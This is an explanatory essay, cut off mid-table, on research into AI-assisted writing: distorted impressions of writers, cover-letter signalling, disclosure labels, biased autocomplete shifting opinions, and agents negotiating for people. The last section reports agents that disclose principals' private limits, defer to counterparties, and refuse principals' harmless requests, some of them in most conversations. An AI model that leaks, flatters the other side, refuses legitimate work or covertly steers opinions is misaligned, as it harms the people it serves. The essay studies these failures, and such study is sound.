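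In the main study, 1,501 writers each gave their opinion on three political proposals, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. For each proposal they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then produced another paragraph from the rating, the list or the writer's paragraph. The researchers asked the writers to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

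Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and usually changed very little. In 63% of cases they preferred it to their own for explaining their opinion. They had already written a paragraph themselves, so they weren't just saving effort. In about half of these cases, they said the AI's version reflected their opinion better.

Other people then rated the paragraphs on 29 qualities without knowing that AI had written any of them. The main comparison left out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own text, because people would rarely send an AI version they liked less.

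| How the text or its writer seemed | Change with AI (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

All 29 ratings shifted. Writers also seemed richer, more likely to be native English speakers and much better educated. The odds that a reader would put them at a higher level of education were 5.3 times as high. For example, a 50% chance that a reader would think a writer had a degree would rise to about 84%.

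Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with what the writers had said about themselves, and found that AI had made the impressions less accurate. Without this comparison, a change in impressions wouldn't show that they had become worse, because people who write badly may know a great deal. Writers don't always describe themselves correctly, but this is the most direct evidence that readers end up with a less true picture of them.

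AI also made writers seem more alike, because it changed the weakest impressions most. Writers whose own text sounded unusually hesitant gained 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who already sounded very sure gained fewer than three. If two engineers used AI to draft their writing, their manager would find it harder to tell which one had doubts.

The three models shifted readers' impressions by nearly the same amount, an average of 8.6 to 8.8 points across 20 qualities rated out of 100. The writer's input mattered more. The average shift was 10.5 points when the AI saw only a number for how much the writer agreed, and 4.8 when it rewrote a full paragraph. Writing a first draft without AI therefore seems to prevent about half the distortion.

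### Trust and persuasion

To test whether these impressions affect what readers do, the researchers gave 802 new readers real money. For each of four paragraphs, each reader could give the author any part of 20p. The researchers said they would triple the gift and the author could then return some of it, so a larger gift showed more trust. In fact, the authors made no decisions, and every reader got back one and a half times what they had given.

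Readers gave 1.56p more to writers of AI-assisted paragraphs. The difference was 0.58p when the AI had barely changed how the writer came across, and 2.49p when it had changed that a lot.

Another 7,996 readers rated their own opinions before and after reading. AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further towards the writer's position, on a 100-point scale, than paragraphs people had written alone. This difference again depended on distortion. It was 2.87 points where distortion was high and not significant where distortion was low.

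Part of that pattern may arise because AI distorted weak writing most, so the highly distorted pairs probably included many human paragraphs that would have persuaded few people anyway. Clarifying a muddled argument can help the reader as well as the writer. But in the trust game, readers rewarded the person for qualities that the AI had supplied.

### Attempts to reduce the distortion

Writers welcomed some of these changes. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average acceptance was 81 for seeming clearer but 35 for seeming more extreme. Röttger and colleagues suspected that writers didn't know about the distortions they disliked, so they showed another group pop-up warnings, for instance that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI's text or preferred it.

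The researchers conclude that ignorance probably isn't the explanation. But a general warning doesn't tell writers how readers will take a particular paragraph. A writer who placed herself at 70 might well edit the text if she learned that readers would place her at 85.

Telling the AI about the problem and asking it to preserve the writer's position didn't clearly help either. The apparent increase in extremity fell only from 7.4 to 6.2 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

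Choosing among several drafts did work. The researchers trained two reward models, which are programs that predict how people will rate something. One predicted how extreme each AI draft would seem to readers. The other used the writer's list of reasons to predict how extreme the writer's own paragraph would have seemed. The AI wrote about ten drafts, and the system picked the one closest to the writer's predicted position, penalising drafts more for being too extreme than for being too mild.

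Selecting milder drafts cut the distortion by 54.6%, from 7.4 to 3.4 points. But it also lowered the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's version to their own, from 58.9% to 48.8%. Readers who find a writer extreme also tend to find them confident and clear, so the milder drafts lost about a quarter of the gains in apparent confidence and clarity that writers liked.

Röttger and colleagues think this gives developers little reason to reduce distortion. But the milder version was only modestly less popular, since writers still chose it almost half the time. An employer who needs honest forecasts might accept a slightly less popular tool, even if a company selling to individual writers would not.

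### What a cover letter can prove

AI can change a reader's impression of a writer, and it can also make a message less informative about the writer. The *signal value* of a message is what it reveals about its writer beyond its content, such as effort, skill or sincerity. Economists have studied signal value most closely in job applications, where they can check whether applicants who send better letters are better workers.

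They start from a theory that Michael Spence published in 1973. In this theory, a signal separates strong applicants from weak ones only if it costs the weak ones more to produce. Suppose that an applicant gains £60 on average if an employer believes she is strong, and that we can measure a letter's quality in points. Each point costs a strong applicant £2 worth of time and a weak one £6. A ten-point letter would cost a weak applicant £60, her entire gain, so it isn't worth writing. It costs a strong applicant £20, which leaves her £40 better off. The employer can therefore take a ten-point letter as good evidence that the applicant is strong.

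More generally, if being thought strong is worth *B* units of effort, and each point takes a weak applicant *w* units and a strong applicant *s* units, a letter needs *B/w* points to deter weak applicants from imitating strong ones. Writing that letter takes a strong applicant *B × s/w* units of effort.

| Invented case | Cost per point, strong | Cost per point, weak | Points needed | Total cost to a strong applicant |
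|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | £2 | £6 | 10 | £20 |
| AI halves both costs | £1 | £3 | 20 | £20 |
| AI helps weak applicants more | £1 | £2 | 30 | £30 |
| Letters cost nothing | £0 | £0 | No number is enough | Nothing, but the letter proves nothing |

If AI halves the effort everyone needs to write a letter of a given quality, strong applicants still work as hard as before, because they have to write a letter twice as good to stand out. If AI helps weak applicants more, strong applicants have to work harder than they did before AI. A page of text can also only be so good. If the best possible letter scores 25 points, letters stop separating strong applicants from weak ones in the third case, well before writing them becomes effortless.

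*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) analyses a more detailed version in which companies choose what AI help to sell and at what price. Here too, easier imitation can leave people worse off even when employers still identify every strong applicant, because the extra work of standing out can outweigh the time AI saves. A company can profit from making its tool better for weak applicants, since strong ones then buy more help to stay ahead. Applicants can avoid some of this by providing evidence that AI is less able to supply, such as a supervised work trial. The analysis is purely theoretical, but it explains why making writing easier need not make applying for jobs easier.

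### What happened to cover letters

The best evidence comes from Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs by naming a price and writing a brief letter. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how closely letters for coding jobs addressed the particular job. Before large language models, a clearly more tailored letter improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailored letters also predicted who would complete the job successfully. After the models spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted success.

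In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that wrote a tailored letter with one click. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined 5.8 million bids from before and after the launch. Letters improved most among workers who had previously written the most generic ones. The link between tailored letters and callbacks, in which the employer contacts the worker, fell by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. Employers turned to workers' track records instead, and the link between reputation scores and callbacks grew by 22%.

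People who didn't use the tool also benefited less from tailoring their letters. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 36% for their letters, compared with 70% for letters from the tool. Some of them may have used ChatGPT, which had just become much better at writing. But employers also couldn't see who had used the tool, so they had reason to discount good letters from everyone.

It is less clear how much this changed who got the work. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which letters reveal nothing, and estimated that employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, pay or job completion in the five months after the tool's launch. Employers could still have chosen worse workers, though a sharp drop in quality would probably have lowered the completion rate.

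In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026), whether AI makes writing less informative depends on whose writing it improves most. If it improves experts' writing much more than other people's, readers can tell the two groups apart more easily.

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright tested in 2023 whether readers could still recognise expertise when writers used ChatGPT. They had 343 people write job applications or business pitches in a field they knew and in one they didn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Experienced employers and investors judged which texts came from experts, and their errors were 4% to 9% larger when the writers could use ChatGPT. But for writers from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT made the judgements more accurate. The researchers suggest that people with weaker English need to know a subject to get good text about it from ChatGPT.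 This gain in accuracy would shrink if newer models need less guidance from an expert.

Better writing may also fail to make employers more interested in the writer. For *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues had 137 students at Dutch universities write cover letters to large companies in the spring of 2024, some with ChatGPT and some without. Recruiters from those companies rated the ChatGPT letters higher, but were no more likely to want to interview the applicants who wrote them. ChatGPT had improved the standard parts, such as the introduction, while the recruiters cared more about why the applicant wanted the job. That part didn't improve, even though the students had repeatedly asked ChatGPT for help with it.

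### When readers know that AI helped

The readers in Röttger and colleagues' experiments had no reason to think of AI. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) showed that a label changes how readers interpret the same words. In the study, 280 people imagined organising a neighbourhood event with an invented character called John and then receiving a message in which he thanked them, apologised, boasted or blamed them. Half the participants saw a note that AI had helped to write parts of the message. ChatGPT had written all the messages, so only the note differed between the groups.

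| John's message | Warmth without the note (1 to 7) | Warmth with the note |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The note made John seem less warm when he gave thanks or apologised, but made no significant difference when he boasted or blamed others. A general dislike of AI use doesn't explain this, because it would have made him seem less warm in all four cases.

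Khadpe and colleagues think people instead treat a labelled message as weaker evidence of the sender's character. In an earlier study, they asked 119 people how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write such a message. They divided the first rating by the sum of the two, so a score of 0.5 means the message is not evidence of warmth or coldness. An apology scored 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it. The label removed the apology's value as evidence without making John look cold.

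By the same reasoning, a label should make blame seem less cold. Scores moved in that direction in both studies, but the changes could be due to chance. In earlier work by Hohenstein and Jung, cited by Khadpe and colleagues, people held a sender less responsible for a conversation that went badly if they knew AI was involved. So a manager who openly uses AI to write feedback might give less offence when he criticises, but his praise would also mean less.

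Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, asked 261 people in Japan to rate the writers of various texts, then told them that AI had written or edited some percentage of each text and asked them to rate the writers again. Ratings fell further as this percentage rose. They fell most for letters to friends, such as thanks or encouragement to someone in hospital. Compared with ratings for factual descriptions, ratings for these letters fell about half a point more for caring and likability on seven-point scales, and about a third of a point more for trustworthiness. Participants who knew more about AI tended to be more forgiving.

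The participants may have guessed that the researchers expected their ratings to change, but their comments show what they thought was missing from writing done with AI. Some felt that an apology written with AI couldn't be sincere, and others that the author had made too little effort. When the researchers told participants that AI had written none of a text, some thought more highly of its author than before.

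### Why it pays to keep quiet

In personal communication, readers don't seem to protect themselves by suspecting AI in every message. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) compared what people think of a sender when they know that AI wrote a message, when they know that a person did, and when nobody tells them. The experiment had 647 participants and covered personal and professional messages from friends and strangers. Dolan (2026) reports that people judged senders harshly when they knew about the AI. But according to an account from the University of Michigan, those who were told nothing thought as well of the sender as those who knew that a person had written the message. Even frequent users of AI were hardly more suspicious than other people.

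AI can raise or lower trust in the sender, depending on whether readers know it was used. When they don't know, they credit the sender with the message's clarity and apparent care, as though these had taken the usual skill and effort. Once they know, they can't tell how much credit the sender deserves, so they give less.

Disclosing AI help may not leave the sender worse off overall. Someone who writes badly might gain more from better text than she loses by admitting to the help. With an apology, the loss could easily be larger than the gain, because much of the value lies in the effort. Khadpe and colleagues tested different labels on the same text, while Röttger and colleagues tested changes to the text without labels. Their experiments also used different scales and kinds of message, so the results can't simply be added together.

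A sender who uses AI usually does better by hiding it. But if most senders hide it, readers may eventually give less weight to everyone's writing, as employers did on Freelancer.com. Those employers may have become suspicious sooner than someone who gets a single kind message from a friend would, because they saw about 50 letters for each job and could notice how similar the letters had become. Cui and colleagues found that the effect was larger among employers who had hired before.

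Reliable labels for AI use could restore some of what writing reveals about the writer. In a second experiment by Abbas Nejad and colleagues, 401 recruiters judged letters from the first experiment. They were no better than chance at telling which writers had used ChatGPT. When the researchers told them who had used it, the recruiters rated the best letters written without AI more highly and were more likely to invite those applicants to the next stage. Voluntary labels are unlikely to achieve this, because the people who would have to disclose their AI use are the ones who lose by doing so. This is one argument for a legal duty to disclose.

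A label would also be more useful if it described what the AI had done. In Nakano and colleagues' study, most of the comments calling the use of AI appropriate were about texts in which it had supposedly done less than half the work. A reader who sees only "written with AI" can't tell whether the writer used it to correct her grammar or never thought about the message at all.

### Strangers and colleagues

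In the study by Röttger and colleagues, readers did not know the writers, and they read single paragraphs about politics, all from the UK. The writers had little to lose if readers misjudged them. An engineer whose reputation depends on her forecasts might edit the AI's text more carefully. Her manager can also ring her, and after three launches together he knows roughly what she means by "likely".

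But knowing someone can also make a distortion more misleading. If the engineer is normally cautious and her AI drafter makes one email sound certain, a stranger would see only a confident writer. Her manager, who knows she is cautious, might conclude that something had changed and that the March date was now safe. He could learn to allow for the drafter if she always used it, but not if she used it only on busy days. The email would reflect her real view only if the AI had also made her more certain, which is a separate question about her judgement.

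A new colleague has no track record to help the manager correct a false impression of her. Cui and colleagues warn that relying on reputation instead of letters may favour established workers over newcomers. The same could happen in an office where everyone's emails sound equally competent. The manager would probably trust the people he already knew, and a careful new engineer would have to wait for her first few forecasts to come true before he trusted her too.

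## Do people who let AI write for them keep their own judgement?

An AI drafter can change what the engineer thinks as well as how she sounds. Suppose she starts an email unsure about March, accepts a confident sentence from the drafter, adds two reasons of her own and ends up believing it. The email honestly states her opinion, but she might have reached a different one by writing alone. Experiments show that biased assistants shift writers' opinions, usually without the writers noticing. Records of real conversations contain few cases of obvious harm, but most influence of this kind would not show up in them.

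### Signs of trouble in real conversations

The largest body of evidence on real use comes from *Who's in Charge?*, in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Researchers looked for three ways a conversation could leave someone less able to run their own life. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest.

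| Type of distortion | What could go wrong | In the forest example |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI leads the user to false beliefs | She comes to believe that a forest with endangered species is degraded scrubland |
| Value judgement | The user leaves moral judgements to the AI, whose values may replace her own | She knows the forest matters, but the AI pressures her into putting economic needs first |
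| Action | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve her values | She wants to protect the forest, but the AI writes a public comment that does not express her position |

Claude itself rated each conversation's potential to cause each distortion, from "none" to "severe". In a test sample, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, given to about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe ratings for the other two distortions were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

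The rates were much higher in conversations about personal matters. Counting moderate cases too, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had some potential for distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Software development made up about 40% of all use.

The potential for harm does not always lead to harm. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to the power of a doctor, who controls a patient's medicines and explains the illness to them, but harms the patient only by acting against the patient's interests. Similarly, a man who asks AI to write every message to his girlfriend may be sending exactly what he wanted to say. A transcript rarely contains enough about his values to tell.

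The researchers therefore also searched for signs of actual harm. They found that users had adopted or acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent AI-written or AI-coached messages to romantic interests, former partners or relatives. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some messages made a conflict worse or got the sender blocked.

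These figures are probably too low, because the researchers could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation and expressed it. Someone who has just ruined a relationship may not do that. But people also regret messages they write alone, and the study had no comparison group to show how often.

Users' ratings are a weak safeguard. In a separate sample of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were lower when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but people who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Developers use such feedback in training, so they could reward answers that users later regret. However, in a test on invented conversations, the model that Anthropic uses to predict people's preferences did not clearly encourage or discourage such answers.

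In the rated sample of more than 500,000 conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June, but stayed below 10%. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but a new model alone would probably have caused a sudden jump rather than an increase over several months.

Conversations on personal topics became more common during the year, but the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. People may also have left less feedback about basic mistakes as the models made fewer of them, so that personal conversations made up more of the remaining feedback. The increase is therefore weak evidence that Claude's effect on its users got worse.

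### A comment that misstates its sender's view

In the forest example, the woman who asks AI to write her public comment may only be short of time. She still knows the facts, wants to protect the forest and could write the comment herself. Yet the officials who read the AI's comment will count her as holding a view she does not hold.

AI can change a writer's conclusion even when she wrote the first draft herself. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which three small commercial models revised 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021. The models often changed an essay's conclusion even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars", because the drawbacks were too great. Claude's corrected version dropped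 "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently and "truly reap their advantages". This turned the student's doubt about whether the cars were worth having into a doubt only about timing.

The same researchers asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot. About half of the 55 relied on it heavily. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among heavy users than among people without AI. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them. Those who used the chatbot only for information or advice, or not at all, wrote much like people without access to it.

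Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so people who already lacked a firm opinion may have relied on it more. The experiment also does not show whether heavy users changed their minds or only submitted a neutral essay.

### Opinions that shift during writing

In a 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues, about 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an AI assistant that suggested text favouring one side. The assistant influenced both what its users wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), most participants did not notice the bias. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that writing with AI feels like "expressing my own thoughts with some aid" rather than being persuaded.

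Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in March 2026 and described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone, some got AI suggestions of about 24 words that favoured the tests, and others read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without its help.

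People who wrote with the AI's suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to its side on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. About 30% of those who had suggestions accepted none of the suggested words, yet their opinions shifted too. Their earlier opinions probably don't explain this, because people who reject every suggestion are, if anything, more likely to have disagreed with the AI from the start.

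For the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks in advance. The 1,097 participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those with a biased assistant shifted towards its side, while the opinions of those without one did not change. Most people who saw the biased suggestions considered the AI reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

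Telling people about the bias, before or just after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. The writers studied by Röttger and colleagues also preferred AI-assisted text even when they knew how it distorted the way they came across. A label such as "this assistant may be biased" therefore seems unlikely to protect people much. The danger is greatest if many people use the same assistant. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports a concern that one biased model could shift a whole population's position on a policy.

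### How a suggestion becomes an opinion

There are three plausible explanations: suggestions may set the starting point for people's thinking, people may persuade themselves as they write, and they may skip reasoning they would otherwise have done. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, looked for such processes by interviewing 19 people who had just written with a biased assistant, as they watched a replay of their session. The researchers also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

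AI suggestions appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before the writer had worked out what to write next. Writers then asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of what they thought. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". The participant found each sentence acceptable, but the essay ended up covering topics they had not meant to discuss.

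The larger data set fits this account. With the critical assistant, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of the text. Across all topics, seeing at least one suggestion about a topic roughly quadrupled the odds that a person wrote about it. The odds were still 65% higher when counting only the words people typed themselves.

Part of this link must come from writers influencing the suggestions, since the assistant continues whatever they have begun, and someone already writing about bullying will get suggestions about bullying. But that wouldn't explain why people with the critical assistant wrote about such different things from people with the positive one.

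People who accept an AI's suggestion may then persuade themselves that it is right, since people tend to find arguments more convincing when they have made or developed them themselves. One participant accepted the AI's general sentence about social media connecting people around the world, then felt a need to explain why it was true and used personal experience as evidence.

Psychologists have several theories of why writing something changes what people believe. People may change their opinion to relieve the discomfort of disagreeing with what they have written, infer their opinion from it, or find that the arguments they wrote about come to mind more easily. The third theory most simply explains why people who accepted none of the suggestions still changed their opinions, although the suggestions could also have affected what those people wrote in their own words. As Williams-Ceci told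 Dolan, the experiments were not designed to tell these theories apart.

It is harder to show that people who write with AI skip reasoning. Participants told Bhat and colleagues that judging a ready-made sentence took less effort than thinking of one, and two of them began accepting suggestions without reading to the end. But people who wrote with AI took about 31% of their text from it and finished only about 7.5% sooner. Reading and judging suggestions evidently took up much of the time they saved by typing less. They may have thought nearly as hard as they would have without AI, but about its ideas instead of their own.

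Smart replies are short, ready-made answers that an email or messaging app offers under a message. Wenker (2023), in *Who Wrote this?*, argues that even these can lead to a *loss of agency*, where agency means the power both to decide and to act. Even if the developer is not biased, a user in a hurry may accept whatever is offered, someone who trusts the software may stop checking it, and seeing the options may lead someone to an answer they would not have thought of.

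In one of Wenker's examples, a system might suggest "Yes, I did", "Yes, it's done" and "No, I didn't" as replies to the message "Did you print the document?" None of these is a way to ask which document the sender means. Similarly, a manager who sees only "Sounds good" and "Thanks!" under the engineer's email might approve the plan without asking what probability the engineer meant by "likely".

In Wenker's experiment, smart replies affected both what people wrote and how they behaved. But Wenker argues that people don't necessarily lose agency when software gains it. A manager who can answer ten routine messages from a train gains some power to act, even if he loses some choice over the wording.

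### When the assistant takes no side

In the experiments on opinions, researchers told the assistants to favour one side. Ordinary products seldom have such instructions, so they may shift opinions less. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested assistants that were told not to recommend anything or promote any values.

In this experiment, 200 Americans wrote advice on three real dilemmas that set personal interests against obligations to other people. After each dilemma, they filled in a questionnaire about what mattered to them in life. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed list of considerations that the same three models had produced.

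After the conversations, people gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones, mainly because they valued their own advancement more. They did not report caring much less about others. Compared with reading the list, the conversations had an effect large enough to move a typical person from the middle of the group to between 64th and 70th place out of 100. All three AI models had a similar effect. People's advice did not become more alike.

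By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than reading the list, so the extra time spent on the problem could explain some of the shift. Still, a brief change can matter if someone acts during it, for example by accepting a job in another city before their priorities return to normal.

### Deference, lost skills and lost autonomy

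People also change their minds for good reasons, and an AI that drafts text for them can supply those reasons. One writer whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the AI's suggestions. If that writer considered these problems and concluded that they mattered, the AI had broadened the writer's thinking. A person can use someone else's idea without losing any epistemic autonomy.

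The best reply to this defence is that the suggestions changed people's views more than a list of the AI's arguments did. If people had changed their minds only because the arguments were good, reading the list should have had about the same effect. Some may have skimmed it, but the difference suggests that part of the shift came from writing with AI rather than from the strength of the arguments.

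Deference, or accepting someone else's judgement in place of one's own, can also be sensible. Sharma and colleagues do not count it as harmful in itself, since children defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them. An engineer writing in her third language has good reason to let AI decide whether a request sounds polite. Deference becomes a problem when it leads her to believe something false or act against her own values.

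On the account in *Who's in Charge?*, losing a skill reduces a person's control over their life only if they need that skill to see their situation accurately, to judge what matters to them or to act on that judgement. For example, few people can still navigate by the stars, but those who have GPS are no less able to go where they want.

By this standard, forgetting how to format a formal letter hardly matters, but losing the ability to work out one's reasons in writing may. When the engineer tries to explain why March is likely, she may discover that she is relying on a promise the supplier made in the autumn and never repeated. If an AI supplied a plausible reason for her, it could save her ten minutes, but she might not notice the gap. If this happened often enough, she might get worse at noticing such gaps, and her forecasts would become less accurate even when she wrote alone.

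People can also lose some autonomy without losing any skill or choosing to defer to anyone. Participants in the autocomplete experiments could write perfectly well, and most believed their opinions were entirely their own.

### Telling help from substitution

One obvious test is to ask writers whether a text feels like theirs. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), people felt they owned a text mainly if it contained their own ideas or they had done the writing. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested interfaces that deliberately slow people down, including one that asks for the user's own position before the AI writes anything. All of them increased users' sense of ownership compared with ordinary ChatGPT.

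The people Bhat and colleagues interviewed mostly felt in full control while the assistant was choosing their topics. One noticed that they had moved away from a neutral position, but was comfortable with this because they could always change the text back. A feeling of ownership therefore can't show whether someone's judgement is still their own.

A better test would check what the writer can do without the drafter. The engineer would write down her forecast and her reasons before opening it. After she sent the email, a researcher would ask her to explain the forecast without looking at the text, then tell her that the supplier had missed a deadline. She should be able to give better reasons than before and see at once how the delay would affect the launch if the drafter had helped her think. If it had replaced her own thinking, she might remember the sentence about March but not know what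 it depended on.

Researchers could also give some writers AI drafts with good arguments for a conclusion, and give others drafts with bad arguments for the same conclusion. Writers who use their own judgement should move much further towards the conclusion when the arguments are good. If both groups moved equally far, the AI would be replacing their judgement, even if they were satisfied with the result.

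Asking for the user's position first is promising, but it takes some of the time that people hope to save and is unnecessary for routine messages, such as an email that moves a meeting to Tuesday. Bhat and colleagues propose that assistants complete sentences at the cursor only when the writer's direction is already clear. Suggestions that could change the topic or argument would appear less often and off to the side, with alternatives, so that the writer could finish a thought before looking at them.

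## Does an agent that answers for someone represent that person?

When an agent answers for someone (its principal), that person does not see each message before the agent sends it, and has to trust the agent to say what they would want said. In tests from 2026, many agents revealed facts their principals wanted kept private, and some refused their principals' harmless requests. Pairs of agents also agreed on plans and then failed to follow them. Even when an agent is openly an AI, the person receiving its messages may not be able to tell from them what its principal has decided.

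### When the agent helps the wrong person

Developers train AI models to help whoever is talking to them. In an ordinary chat that is the user, but in a negotiation it may be someone who gains when the user loses. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) links the resulting failures to sycophancy, a tendency to defer to the current speaker that models learn from training on people's ratings.

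They illustrate this with a woman whose agent is asking $15,000 for her used car. She will accept as little as $12,000, but has told the agent not to reveal this or that she is keen to sell. The buyer says the price is high and asks for the lowest she would take. The agent replies, "Honestly, the seller would go as low as $12,000." The buyer then offers $11,500 in cash, take it or leave it. The agent says this works, promises to check with the seller, and adds that she seems "pretty motivated".

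The agent's two replies would have been helpful if the buyer had been the user, but the agent is acting for the seller. It has revealed her minimum, accepted less, given in to pressure and shown that she is eager. It could still check with her before closing the deal, but the buyer no longer has any reason to offer more.

An agent can also keep a secret in conversation and then give it away in writing, for example by advertising the car as "willing to take $12k". It can even give a secret away while bargaining hard. In an example from *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), an internet provider offered a customer a $140 credit. Her agent asked for $165, but threatened a formal complaint if they could not agree on at least $145. That was her private limit, and the deal closed at $145.

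Liu also tested a simple rule-following program, which captured, on average, 70% of the gain available above its principal's limit. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit, the gain fell to zero. The counterparty was a program that always offered exactly the limit once it had that information. Liu notes that AI negotiators often fail to exploit such information, so this result is a worst case.

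### When the agent refuses to help its principal

An agent that refused every request would leak nothing but would be useless, so Li and Shi also tested harmless requests from the principal, such as a request to summarise her own notes about the car sale. Their benchmark has 75 scenarios, in which another AI plays the counterparty. They compared 13 models on 36 of them under three sets of instructions, and AI judges decided whether the agent had failed its principal.

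Nine models failed in at most 19.5% of conversations. GLM-4.6 failed in 46%, GPT-5 mini in 54%, GPT-5 in 71% and Qwen3.5-27B in 75%. The three worst models leaked information in only 3% of conversations but refused legitimate requests in 67%, even without instructions to be careful. Li and Shi did not test whether the same models are equally cautious when no third party is involved.

When a seller asks for her own notes, a cautious agent may mistake her for a stranger trying to get them. Li and Shi wrote a prompt telling agents to treat the counterparty as a stranger whose claims of urgency or authority prove nothing. In a separate test of 12 tasks, agents given this prompt refused requests from the person they represented in nine. Labelling each message as coming from that person or from someone else reduced this to three, so part of the problem is that agents confuse the people they are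 talking to.

None of Li and Shi's methods produced an agent that both rarely leaked and rarely refused. They consider this trade-off a structural limit. Liu found a similar pattern when he tried their prompt on one small model. The model broke fewer duties to its principal, but the share of negotiations ending in a deal fell from 59% to 26%.

Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that handle phone disputes for customers, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. The models are older than the leading ones of late 2026. Human counterparties might also apply pressure in ways that an AI playing the part would not.

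Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, tried to improve both sides of the trade-off through training. After each reply, another AI plays the counterparty and tries to work out the principal's private facts from the conversation. The agent's reward is:

R = U − 0.5 × L

U is the reply's progress on the task, from 0 to 1. L is the share of the private facts that the counterparty could recover, with more damaging facts given more weight. Suppose the car seller has two secrets, her minimum price (weight 3) and her eagerness (weight 2). A reply that reveals only the minimum price has an L of 3/5, or 0.6.

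| Reply to the buyer (invented scores) | U | L | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes progress and reveals nothing | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Makes the same progress but reveals the minimum | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.37 |
| Refuses to discuss the price | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula discourages useless refusals more strongly than it discourages leaks, which may explain Huang and colleagues' results with a small trained model on Li and Shi's benchmark. The model's failure rate fell from 41.7% to 12.0%, almost entirely because it refused fewer legitimate requests. Leaks fell only slightly, from 12.0% to 10.2%. A model can therefore become much more useful to its principal without leaking more, so the limit looks less fixed than Li and Shi suggest.

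In Huang and colleagues' own tests, a single reply from one small model revealed 37% of the private information on average before training, weighted by how damaging the information was. After training, this fell to 6%, and the model made slightly more progress on its tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which did not have this training, revealed 11% and 19%. Trained agents that still leaked typically did so by adding an unrequested supporting detail to a reasonable request.

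### A deal does not prove good representation

The law judges human agents, such as brokers and lawyers, by more than whether they close a deal. Liu turned five duties from American agency law into automatic checks and used them to test 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model took part in 1,435 simulated negotiations about matters such as refunds, medical bills and deposits.

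| Duty | What Liu checked | Failure rate, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Never accept terms worse than the principal's limit | 1% to 26% |
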